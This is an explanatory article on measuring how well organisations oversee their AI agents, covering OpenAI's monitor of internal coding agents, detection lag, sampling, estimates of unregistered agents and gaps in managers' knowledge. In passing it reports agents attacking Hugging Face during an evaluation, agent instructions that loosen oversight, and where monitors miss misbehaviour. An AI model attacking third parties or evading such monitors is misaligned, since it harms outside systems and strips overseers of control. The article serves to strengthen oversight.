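OpenAI says an automated monitor reviews tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents and flags misaligned behaviour within 30 minutes, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. Detection takes longer if nobody reads the flag immediately. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor misses less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in bespoke or local set-ups. But 0.1% of ten million runs would be 10,000, and unusual set-ups might produce more surprises. The 30-minute figure also doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's agents, since the company didn't know in July that agents in an evaluation were attacking Hugging Face.

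An average detection lag includes only the incidents that somebody has found. Suppose a deployer discovers 95 incidents within half an hour and five more a year later. Until it finds those five, its average lag is under 30 minutes. The deployer could get a fairer figure from drills, in which an engineer triggers a harmless but forbidden action without warning the people who monitor the agent. It would time their response and count the drills that nobody noticed.

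Sampling alone can delay detection by months. If an agent misbehaves in one run a week and reviewers read a random 5% of runs, they will take 20 weeks on average to catch a bad one, even if they recognise every bad run they read.

### Estimating how many agents are unregistered

A deployer can't inspect the logs of agents it doesn't know about, but it may be able to estimate how many there are. It can use the method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population when they can't catch every animal.

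Suppose a company's login records show 60 agents and its invoices show 50, with 30 on both lists. The company has found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different agents. The invoices include 30 of the 60 agents in the login records, or half. If they also include half of all the company's agents, the total must be about twice 50:

estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

About 20 agents would then be on neither list. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by roughly 15 in either direction.

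The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an agent in the login records is no more or less likely than any other to appear on an invoice. This is often false. If the IT department buys an agent, it will probably give the agent a company login and receive an invoice, while a free tool on an employee's laptop may have neither. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate is too low. If the company had 40 free tools that could never appear on either list, the true total might be 140, but the calculation would still give 100.

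Dependence can also make the estimate too high. One department might pay for agents that use the vendor's logins, while another builds its own agents with company logins and no separate invoice. Matching errors also inflate the estimate. If the company fails to match five agents whose names differ between the two lists, the overlap falls to 25 and the estimate rises to 120. A third source, such as network traffic or a staff survey, would help reveal these problems.

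OpenAI's monitoring shows how a large overlap can mislead. According to AINews, the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported, as well as others. This would suggest that the monitor had missed nothing if employee reports and monitor flags were independent, but both probably catch blatant misbehaviour more easily than subtle misbehaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How we monitor internal coding agents* also questioned the comparison with employee reports.

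### Asking managers to predict the logs

To measure the autonomy gap itself, a deployer has to record what people believe the system does as well as what it actually does. The deployer should ask them before anyone reads the logs, because people who have seen a result may sincerely think they knew it all along.

The refund shop could choose a month that has already ended and ask its managers, engineers and front-line staff the same questions:

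- What share of refunds did someone properly examine before payment?
- What is the largest refund the payment system would let the agent make?
- How many times did the agent refer a case to a person?
- If the agent broke a rule, how long would it take us to find out?

Each person would answer alone, giving a best estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer. They could also answer "don't know", which would separate ignorance from false belief. An analyst who hadn't seen the answers would then work out the true figures from the logs, barrier tests and drills.

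Suppose the operations director estimates that staff examined 90% of refunds. They actually examined 300 of 4,000, or 7.5%, so the director has overestimated human involvement by 82.5 percentage points. If the front-line staff answered "about 10%", the shop would also learn that they knew roughly the right figure but it had not reached the director.

The shop should report the average size of the errors as well as their average direction, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 20 people give four ranges each, about 72 of the 80 ranges should contain the right answer. If only 40 do, people are much too confident in what they know about the agent.

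The exercise depends on good records, and the analyst might need a seeded-error test as well as the logs to answer the first question. Managers who know the exercise is coming may look up the figures beforehand, which would be good for the shop, but the exercise would then no longer show what they had believed. If the shop asks the same questions every quarter, people will learn the answers without necessarily understanding the agent any better.

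### Privacy, cost and who should see the results

Detailed logs can contain customers' addresses, employees' private drafts and a record of how quickly each person approves requests. Organisations can limit the intrusion by having software review the full logs and restricting how much people read. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor processes full conversations, including the agent's written reasoning, but people see only the interactions that appear problematic.

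Anthropic's study reported groups of similar actions and left out any group that came from too few calls or customers. This protects customers but can also hide a rare and risky deployment. A company that measures its own agents may need a trusted person with permission to examine such cases individually.

Automated reading is cheap. Sanko and Tian estimated that using GPT-5.4 to classify 1.37 million lines of agent instructions would cost between $1,000 and $1,500. They instead used a combination of two classifiers that cost less than a tenth as much and was slightly more accurate. On a test set, the combination still missed 39% of the lines that loosened oversight. Following up the results can cost far more than producing them. If a monitor flags 1% of 10,000 runs a day and each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, the investigations take nearly 17 hours of work a day.

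The engineers who control permissions need the full results of the reach tests, but the deployer shouldn't circulate them widely, since a list of failed barriers would also help an attacker. The board could manage with a short list of unsupervised irreversible actions, the detection lag from drills and the managers' prediction errors. Front-line staff should see the figures for their own process because they are well placed to notice if the analyst has misunderstood it.

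Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be accountable for the outcome. That leader needs the measurement results, but also has the most to lose if they are embarrassing. Someone outside the leader's department, such as an internal auditor, should therefore receive them at the same time.

A deployer that buys its agent from a vendor may not have the records to calculate any of this. Before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another product, it should find out which logs the vendor will supply.
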